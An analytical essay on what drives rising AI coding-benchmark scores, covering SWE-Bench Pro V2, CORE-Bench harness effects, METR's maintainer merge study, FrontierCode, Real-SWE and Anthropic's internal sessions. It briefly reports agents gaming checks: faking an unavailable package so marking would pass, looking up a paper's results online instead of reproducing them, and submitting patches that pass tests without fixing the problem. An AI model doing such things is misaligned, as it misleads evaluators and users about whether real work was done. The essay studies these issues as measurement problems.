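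SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues made at Scale AI and Reflection AI, goes much further. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it. They and the project team changed 391 tasks individually and discarded 89, which leaves 642. More than half of the 391 needed changes only to the marking, such as running the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Another 119 had tests that required something the instructions never stated, which was usually fixed by adding a short sentence to the instructions. The engineers discarded tasks with wrong tests rather than rewriting the tests to suit the instructions.

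To test each repair from the review of the flagged tasks, a second engineer wrote a solution using only the new text, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The repair was accepted only if that solution passed. This is a much better check than asking whether the text looks complete.

The agents can't reach anything on the network except the model, and the marking software applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy mattered because some agents that couldn't download a package they needed made a fake one in their own environment, and the old marking would have accepted it.

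These are some of the results:

| Model and harness | 642 tasks | Hard split, 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four tasks. Even Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, passed 87%. So models can reach a high pass rate even when they can't look anything up, and looking up answers during the test can't be the main reason current models do well on tasks of this kind.

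The Hard split contains 51 tasks that at least two of five model families failed. It separates the weaker models much better than the full set of 642 tasks does. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra are two points apart on the full set, but Gemini solves 30 of the hard tasks and Astra solves 46. Because the Hard split is so small, a difference of a few points between two models on it means little.

### What the repairs did to the scores

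A few models have scores on both versions, which gives an idea of how much the faults had lowered their original scores. The developers reported those original scores, and Morph collected them.

| Model | Original | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% |

That is a rise of 22 to 31 points without any new model, as large as many jumps people attribute to better models. The discarded tasks can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 472 of the original 731 tasks and 613 of the 642 in V2, so it passed at least 141 more tasks after the repairs. Some of the gain could also come from harnesses and time limits, which may differ between the two sets of runs.

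The four models also scored within two points of each other on the original benchmark, but they are eight points apart on V2. The same faulty tasks seem to have kept them all from scoring much above 64% on the original.

Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, scored 80.0% on the original benchmark, 15 points (about 113 tasks) more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol fails only 29 tasks in V2, so most of the extra tasks that Fable 5 passed must be ones that V2 dropped or that Sol can do under V2's conditions. The rise from 65% to 80% on the original may come less from writing difficult code than from getting past unclear instructions and odd tests. A model could do that through the useful skill of following a project's habits closely, or it could simply remember the fix.

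### What V2 can't settle

V2 has no results for GPT-5 or any other model from 2025, so it shows how well the best models perform now but not how much they have improved. The 23.3% and 99.4% scores are therefore not points on the same trend.

The way the tasks were chosen may also have favored the models being tested. To find faulty tasks, Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and had an AI judge decide whether the model or the task caused each failure. The same models were then scored on the repaired benchmark. A task that Opus 5 failed therefore had an extra chance of being repaired or removed, while a task it passed for a bad reason did not. The effect on the total score is limited, however. The audit of failures flagged 39 tasks that a separate comparison of instructions and tests had missed. If those tasks had stayed in the benchmark unchanged and Opus 5 had failed all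 of them, its score would still be about 93%. The Hard split is more exposed to this kind of selection because its tasks were chosen based on model failures.

Memorization is harder to rule out. The public fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off network access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, hoping to keep AI companies from training on them. This safeguard is weak because anybody can download the code. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, objects that the problem, the discussion and often the exact solution are already in the training data.

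Scale AI's set of 276 private tasks is the best check on whether models have memorised the solutions, because the code belongs to startups and has never been public. The top score there rose from 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 to 51.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 in 2026, so models have clearly become better at code they can't have memorised or looked up. But the size of this rise is doubtful too. Opus 4.5 scored 23.4% on the private tasks and Opus 4.6 scored 47.1%, although Anthropic's own results for the two on the public tasks differ by less than two points. Morph notes that Scale AI ran Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent and Opus 4.5 in its earlier harness, so the change of harness probably produced a good part of that jump.

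### How much of the rise has a known cause

For the first 24 points or so of the 57, there are measurements that point to a cause other than a better model:

| Change | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| High instead of medium effort | 23.3% to 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 250 turns and no limit on cost | 25.9% to 41.8% | 15.9 |
| The developer's harness instead of Scale AI's | 41.8% to about 48% | about 6 |
| Everything else | about 48% to 80.3% | about 33 |

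The first two rows are the most reliable because they compare GPT-5 with itself in one harness, though the unexplained earlier result of 36.3% leaves the second row uncertain by several points. The third row assumes that GPT-5 would gain as much as Opus 4.5 did, which is only a guess.

Two doublings of the time horizon would account for 19 to 31 of the remaining 33 points, and the ten months between the two models' releases are long enough to account for all 33. But the 33 points also include whatever Mythos 5 gained from retrieved or remembered fixes, minus whatever it lost to broken tests. Cursor's 14-point figure comes from a different model in a different setup. The 26 to 36 tasks above OpenAI's apparent limit amount to four or five points, but they may include honest solutions to tasks that were difficult but not broken.

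Running GPT-5 on V2, in Codex with the network closed, would do more to explain the rise than further argument about the old scores. Current models cost around $3 per task on V2, so a single run would probably cost about $2,000. A score of 80% would mean that most of the rise came from limits, harnesses and faulty tasks, while a score of 50% would mean that the models had improved about as much as the old benchmark suggested.

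## CORE-Bench: one model, different scores in different harnesses

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% within two weeks, although the model stayed the same. A different harness added 36 points, and corrections to the grading added another 18.

### Reproducing a published result

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built it from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences whose code they had managed to run themselves, and kept 45 for testing. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file with the original researchers' notes. It has to install the right software libraries, find and run the right script, and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a classifier or a correlation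 shown in a figure. It passes only if every answer is correct.

The agent writes little new code. Much of the difficulty comes from old software whose components are no longer compatible. In 2024, agents often spent their whole budget repeatedly trying to install the same library.

The harness already affected scores then. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hardest tasks in AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness, and 21.5% in CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that the researchers adapted in a few days. They added hints, such as advice to work out which libraries the code needs before running it, and a check that the agent had submitted its answers in the right format.

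### From 21% to 95%

The benchmark's team at Princeton later rebuilt CORE-Agent with another software library and used it to compare many models, including Opus 4.5, which scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and also reported grading errors. The team checked his results, which Kapoor (2025) describes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The exact scores come from the team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

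| Model, harness and grading | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original CORE-Agent (Sept 2024) | 21.5% | 9.7 of 45, average of three runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5, rebuilt CORE-Agent | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| The same Claude Code run, grading corrected by hand (Dec 2025) | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The best score rose by 74 points over the fifteen months. Only the first 21 points came with a new model, and CORE-Agent also changed in that step.

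The grading errors affected eight tasks. The researchers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range predicted from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader accepted only that number and rejected answers that differed by a rounding error. Some other questions could reasonably be read in more than one way. The team counted Opus 4.5's answers to all eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The total rose by only seven, so either the removed task or one of the eight must already have counted as a pass. Kapoor points out that such errors were hard to notice when the best agents solved 20% of the tasks, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

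The leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so comparing that 95% with CORE-Agent's uncorrected 42% would be unfair. If all eight errors had also counted against CORE-Agent, its corrected score would be 27 of 44, or 61%.

A later revision of the benchmark makes the harness effect for Opus 4.5 look much smaller. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, and 20 tasks where an agent could get the answer from files already there, without reproducing anything. They removed or repaired the affected tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. They then ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the model developer's own harness, and in OpenCode, which is open source.

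| Model | CORE-Agent | Company's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 16 tasks to three, and a three-task lead could easily be chance. CORE-Agent's score nearly doubled, to well above the 61% that the earlier grading corrections could explain. The change of tasks may account for the rest, or the team may have run CORE-Agent differently. Either way, the earlier 36-point gap doesn't look like a fixed property of this model and these two harnesses. But GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in OpenAI's Codex, a difference too large to be chance.

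### What a harness changes during a run

In one of these tasks, the agent has to run a classification program and report how well it performs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found the data folder empty because the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, the same model found the data, but the program crashed because a file path was too long. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause, changed one setting and passed. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it repaired them and passed. In Claude Code, it fixed the crash and computed the right number, but reached the 45-minute limit before submitting it.

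Harnesses offer different tools, which affects how a model approaches a task. Many CORE-Bench questions concern a figure, and an agent can look at the image or find the number in the program's text output. Opus 4.5 looked at a figure in 62% of cases in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code. When agents looked at a figure after the code had run properly, 93% of their answers were correct. But agents in CORE-Agent often looked at one after giving up on the code, and then they were right only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these cases.

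When a command fails, the harness determines how much of the error message the model receives and whether it can try again. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program from scratch. Agents chose the direct fix in 82% of cases in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent. Rewriting may not have caused the failures, because agents may resort to it when an error is especially hard to fix. But the gap was just as wide on the 26 tasks where some agents fixed the error directly and others rewrote the program.

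The model also has no record of its earlier work except what the harness includes in its input. A long run can produce more text than fits, so the harness has to drop or summarise some of it, and the model may then repeat work or miss a requirement. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between three copies of a model. One keeps a list of what is finished, another does a single subtask with no memory of the earlier ones, and the third checks the result but cannot change it. Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this setup, compared with 69.7% with Claude Code alone. The researchers were testing their own system, and the extra planning and checking probably used more computation.

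Their system also lets a run end as a success only after the inspecting copy has confirmed the result. In most harnesses, the model that did the work decides when it is done, and it may stop too early.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses. They conclude that the harness affects which tasks a model can solve. That may be true, but Opus 4.5 would also have solved more tasks with three attempts in a single harness than with one.

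### Does a model work best in the harness it was trained with?

A company can train a model inside its own harness. The model then practises with that harness's tools and its format for editing files, and training reinforces whatever works there. Some of these habits may not fit another harness. Kapoor suggests this as a possible reason why Opus 4.5 did so well in Claude Code. His other suggestion is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but got in the way of a stronger one. He had scores for four Claude models on the original 45 tasks:

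| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Neither explanation fits these scores well. Sonnet 4 already did better in Claude Code, while Opus 4.1, a later and stronger model, did worse. But each score comes from a single run, and the differences are only four to eight tasks for every model except Opus 4.5.

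*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it ran two companies' models in each other's harnesses. Its 114 tasks require both a command line and control of a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% in Claude Code and 13.2% in Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model did far better in its own company's harness, so one harness being better overall can't explain the differences. In two independent harnesses, both models scored between 28% and 35%. We would expect this pattern if training ties a model to its harness, but also if the companies had adapted their harnesses to their models, or if a competitor's model is awkward to connect.

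A company's own harness isn't always the best for its model, though. *CUAWright* (2026) introduces a harness in which GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the WeaveBench tasks, 18 points more than in Codex with the same limit of 200 steps. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 of the revised CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. CAIS found that Claude models did about as well on SWE-Bench Pro with a bare command line as in Anthropic's own tests.

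### Memory, time and money

The computer that runs the harness also affects the score. In Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, looser resource limits raised the score by up to six points. Technical faults ended 5.8% of tasks at the tightest of six resource levels, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap. The drop from 5.8% to 2.1% hardly affected the score, because most of the agents stopped by those faults would have failed anyway. Going from three times the recommended resources to no cap added almost four of the six points.

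On SWE-bench, where most tasks need less memory, the effect was smaller. Anthropic's engineers ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.5 points. In a single run, a difference that small is hard to tell from luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6 points from run to run. So hardware can change which of two close models ranks first, but it can't explain much of a 50-point jump.

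The revised CORE-Bench gives some idea of the effect of time limits, which Anthropic did not measure. Claude Code had 45 minutes per task, while CORE-Agent had five hours and up to 200 steps. The two Claude models failed seven of their 78 runs in Claude Code, and five of those failures were timeouts. If all five had succeeded with more time, the average score would have been six points higher, and Opus 4.6 might have lost little or nothing by moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code.

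A higher limit helps only if the agent is still making progress when it reaches the old one. GPT-5 gained 16 points on SWE-Bench Pro from looser limits on turns and cost. But on CORE-Bench in 2024, raising the cost cap from $4 to $10 per task improved GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%, a gain of about two tasks. Siegel and colleagues explain that its successful attempts were cheap, averaging $0.54, while in failed attempts the agent often got stuck and stayed stuck regardless of the cap.

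### One harness for all models, or the best one for each

A tester can run every model in the same harness or run each model in the harness that suits it best. The Princeton team chose a common harness because it assumed that models and harnesses were largely independent, but it reconsidered after the Opus 4.5 result. Epoch AI notes that measuring what the best systems can do requires products such as Claude Code, but using them makes results harder to reproduce.

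The choice can even reverse a trend. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the score on the original benchmark changed as follows:

| Policy | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent for both | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Code for both | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| The better of the two for each | 51.1% | 77.8% | +26.7 |

A common harness keeps the software constant, but it can hide progress if newer models work differently from the ones it was designed for. Someone who looked only at CORE-Agent would have concluded that Anthropic's models had stopped improving. The result also depends on which common harness the tester picks, as the first two rows show.

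Scoring each model with its best harness comes closer to measuring what a customer can get. But a rise in these scores over time includes improvements in the harnesses, and a score is slightly too high whenever the tester tries several harnesses and keeps the best result. Newer models may also benefit from harnesses that did not exist when testers ran the older models.

Scores can also differ between versions of the same harness. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the revised CORE-Bench was about 40% higher in Codex 0.122 than in the later 0.130.0, where the model ran a third fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

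Old scores can therefore make a new model look like a much bigger advance than it is. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the Princeton team's wider project, lists GPT-5 at 26.7% on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5, released less than four months after GPT-5, has a score of 95.5%, which is 69 points higher. But on the revised tasks, with each model in its own company's harness, GPT-5 solved 33 of 39 and Opus 4.5 solved 35. Most of the 69 points can't have come from Opus 4.5 being a better model, though GPT-5 had the advantage of a 2026 version of Codex, so its result doesn't show what it could have done at its release.

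## Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Most of the scores so far come from automatic tests. On a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) also reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the main version. A patch can pass every hidden test and still be too messy to keep, or contain a bug that no test covers. If this happens often, a jump in the pass rate overstates the gain in usable code.

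### METR's maintainer study

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI models. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. In its main analysis, METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, and it used the 31 failing patches to check that assumption. The maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of 27 tasks.

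The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, and METR didn't tell them which ones came from a model. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks on such old code, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them not to object to missing tests, which helped the models.

The patches included 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all of them at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a score of 100% means that the model's patches were as acceptable as the human ones. After this adjustment, the merge rate is on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that an average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote an acceptable patch on about 23%. The maintainers accepted about 40% of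 the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The 68% has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's intervals leave out. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%, so it is large either way.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* overstates the case by saying that such patches would "never get merged". The maintainers could only accept a patch or request changes, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to a request.

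METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the patch didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was too low in quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

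### Did the merge rate rise at all?

In METR's data, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence. Some readers looked only at the merge rates and saw one step up around the start of 2025, with no improvement after it. They fitted several trend shapes to the merge rates of four of the five models at a time and used each to predict the fifth. A constant merge rate predicted better than a step or a steady rise.

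METR converted both measures into 50% time horizons for each model, using the SWE-bench annotators' estimates of how long each task takes.

| Model, by release date | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
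| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The test results show the same pattern as the merge decisions, with a large gain from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet and small gains afterwards. So the apparent stall in 2025 isn't specific to human review. It may have more to do with these five models and 95 tasks. GPT-5 is also evidence against a lasting jump in early 2025, because its horizon based on maintainers' decisions is the same as the oldest model's.

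Critics of the "no improvement" reading objected that METR had mixed mid-priced Sonnet models with flagships from two companies. The objection has some force. When METR kept only models that led the benchmark at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference between the two trends fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments widened on Sphinx and pytest but seemed to narrow on scikit-learn.

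The error bars are an even bigger problem for both sides. With 95 tasks and merge rates around 23%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about six points, so a gain of less than about 12 points could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months after 3.7 Sonnet. The older of METR's two trends, one doubling of the time horizon in that period, would add roughly 8 to 15 points to a merge rate of 23%, so the study could have missed an ordinary rate of progress. The readers' prediction test has little power either. A sloping line fitted to four noisy points predicts the first or last model badly, so a flat line can predict better even when the true rate is rising.

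The last objection was that a merge decision changes only when the last serious fault disappears. If a new model removes two of a patch's three faults, the merge rate stays the same. The rejection reasons support this, since Opus 4 moved many tasks closer to acceptance but hardly changed the merge rate. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. When it counted every passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the success rate still rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. That makes it less likely that models were progressing quickly in ways the merge rate didn't show. But an 80% cut-off can also miss partial progress. Each model's average rating would be a better test, but METR gives an average only for the human patches, about 90%.

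The data therefore show that in 2025, passing the tests was much easier than satisfying a maintainer. They don't establish whether the merge rate was rising, and they end before Claude Opus 4.5.

### FrontierCode and its blockers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of these projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to work out from the codebase what the maintainer would want.

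For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, even if it fails other criteria, such as readability. Hidden tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others against written instructions. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't show that the fix works. The agent may also change only certain files. When a correct patch merely uses different function names, a language model adapts the tests to it, which avoids the problem of narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

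One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there, so the maintainer made this a blocker for merging.

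Some people will find that too strict, since a reviewer could get it fixed with one comment. The requirement is also partly unstated, which OpenAI treated as a fault in other benchmarks, but FrontierCode is meant to measure whether agents can infer such requirements. To check that the criteria were fair, each task's author tried to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, and wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, though their post applies the figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to grading errors of both kinds in another. Outsiders can't check the figure because the tasks are private.

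The published headline score of 13.4% for the best model, Opus 4.8, covers only Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. The model scored 34.3% on Main, which adds the next 50 tasks, and 51.8% on all 150. That works out to about 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. Neither the failure rate of roughly 87% on Diamond nor the similar pass rate on the easiest tasks describes mergeable work in general.

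### A graded score that is mostly binary

Lu and colleagues report both a pass rate and a score. The score is the weighted share of criteria that a patch meets, but it is zero if the patch fails any blocker. It follows that

$$\text{score} = \text{pass rate} \times \text{average quality of the passing patches}.$$

Cognition reports both numbers for Claude Sonnet 5, which had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on all 150 tasks. Its passing patches therefore met about 93% of the weighted criteria. For other models, the score gives a lower limit on the pass rate. Opus 4.8 must have passed at least 51.8% of the same tasks, and Cognition puts it below Sonnet 5, so the two models look similar on either measure.

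So the score varies only among patches that have passed. Like a merge decision, it doesn't change until the last blocker is gone. Gains on separate blockers therefore multiply, as they do over the steps of a long task. If a task has five independent blockers and a model's chance of clearing each rises from 70% to 90%, the pass rate rises from 17% to 59%. The average share of blockers cleared would show such progress earlier, though it rises by only 20 points in this example.

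Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that gives a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. Epoch AI lists only the rubric score for each model, at that model's best reasoning effort. The harnesses differ between models.

In October 2026, Cognition made the benchmark harder. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. New blockers test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes it in a similar place nearby.

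| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

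The eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are 28 points apart on 2.0. More blockers alone don't explain the wider gap, although they would lower every model's score. If each task had 43% more blockers of the same difficulty, and the blockers were independent, Opus 5.5 would fall to about 42% and Kimi K3 to about 31%. Opus 5.5 did slightly better and Kimi K3 much worse. The larger tasks and new kinds of blockers seem to have hurt the weaker models most.

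Cognition sells an agent meant to solve coding, so it gains from a benchmark on which coding looks unsolved. But its own model, SWE-2, fell more than most on the new version, losing 26 points and dropping from third place to sixth. This could mean its training had suited the old tasks particularly well.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects' maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews often found edge cases that the original missed. Some human patches that maintainers accepted would presumably fail. FrontierCode has no human baseline like METR's 68%, so it is hard to know how far below ordinary human work a score of 45% is.

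### Ten private tasks

Benchmarks differ from everyday work in more than code quality. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code that the company licensed from other businesses. One task begins with a complaint that every invoice is untaxed. The agent has to apply different tax rules for each business, exempt certain customers, look up rates from an outside service and report each completed sale back to it. The instructions are brief, and the agent must find the details in the code and connected services.

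The scores are far below those on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired public benchmark:

| Model | Real-SWE | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% | 95.5% |

There are only ten tasks, and each model attempted each one eight times, so Fable 5.1's 38.8% is 31 successes in 80 runs. Even with 80 runs, the standard error is about 10 points on Miller's assumption about the spread of difficulty, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 59%. The ranking of the top models therefore means little. The 60-point gap to the public benchmark is too large to be explained by this sampling error, but Specific Labs chose the tasks, and a company that builds tests from private code benefits if such code looks hard.

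Real-SWE's pass rate also comes from an automatic verifier, so bad style can't explain the low scores. Private code alone doesn't seem to explain them either. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a benchmark that the data company Snowflake built from 65 of its own merged changes. One version of Snowflake's own agent, using Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts (pass@3), which is compatible in principle with a pass@1 as low as 32%. But across the agents tested, 80% of attempts succeeded on tasks that involved only Java, and 55% on those that also involved C++. Snowflake sells the agent, so it has an interest in high scores, the opposite of Specific Labs' interest. The type of task and the detail in the instructions probably matter more than whether the code is public.

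### From a higher pass rate to more usable code

The share of tasks on which an agent writes a mergeable patch is roughly the pass rate times the share of passing patches that a maintainer would accept. In METR's study, the pass rate averaged 58% and the acceptance rate about 40%. If the acceptance rate stayed at 40%, the rise in the SWE-Bench Pro pass rate from 23% to 80% would increase the share of tasks with a mergeable patch from 9% to 32%, a gain of 23 points instead of 57. If the acceptance rate rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, the gain would be 39 points.

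Nobody has measured the second share on SWE-Bench Pro. It could be lower there, because the average human fix is about 107 lines long, compared with 17 in METR's sample, and a longer patch gives a reviewer more to object to. It could also be higher, because the models are newer. Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode's Main set in June 2026 with 34.3%, and by October Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. The two versions aren't exactly comparable, but the best models have probably also become better at writing acceptable code. Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose writer helped with the benchmark, claims that progress on the benchmark's easiest tasks also sped up a lot towards December 2025.

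Once a model passes 99% of a test set, its pass rate has almost no room to rise. The share of its patches that are fit to merge could still go from 40% to 90%, which would make the model much more useful. A jump in the pass rate can therefore exaggerate a gain in usefulness, and later gains may not show up once the rate is close to 100%.

Even the merge rate is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a rejected patch may need a one-line correction or a complete rewrite. METR asked its maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch themselves, but it doesn't publish a comparison of the two. An agent that responds well to one round of comments could save a maintainer a lot of work even if few of its first attempts are fit to merge.

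## Anthropic's internal sessions: a rise of 50 points in six months

A company can also judge a model's usefulness by tracking the work its own staff give it. Anthropic used such records to report in June 2026 that the success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks had reached 76% in May, up 50 points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. That is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, well above the steady trend in time horizons, which would have raised the rate to between 41% and 53% over the same period.

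### What Anthropic counted

The unit is a Claude Code session, in which an employee makes requests and Claude acts on them, often over several rounds. Anthropic divides the sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. The 76% applies only to open-ended problems, where there is no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like.

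In one of these, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude changed one environment setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Claude did in about two hours what Anthropic considers two to three days of normal work.

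A Claude model judges the results and counts only clear successes that needed no corrections. Anthropic's chart marks Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (once for internal use and once for release) and Opus 4.7. But the 50 points are the difference between two dates, not between two of these models on the same work. Anthropic also warns that changing workloads can make the rates fluctuate in the short term.

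This measure captures things that a fixed test set leaves out. When a problem is new and the codebase is private, an agent can't copy or remember a published fix. Nobody has to write hidden tests in advance, so the right result can be a diagnosis instead of a patch. The requests are as vague as real ones, and an agent fails if someone has to rescue it halfway, even if the final code works.

The drawback is that the November and May tasks differ. Staff may have handed over different kinds of work in May, described it better, given Claude more access or used a newer version of Claude Code.

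### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose that open-ended tasks come in two kinds, and that Claude succeeds on 20% of the harder kind and 80% of the easier kind. If 90% of the tasks in November are hard and only 30% of those in May are, the averages are

$$0.9\times 20\% + 0.1\times 80\% = 26\%, \qquad 0.3\times 20\% + 0.7\times 80\% = 62\%.$$

The success rate has risen by 36 points with no change in the model.

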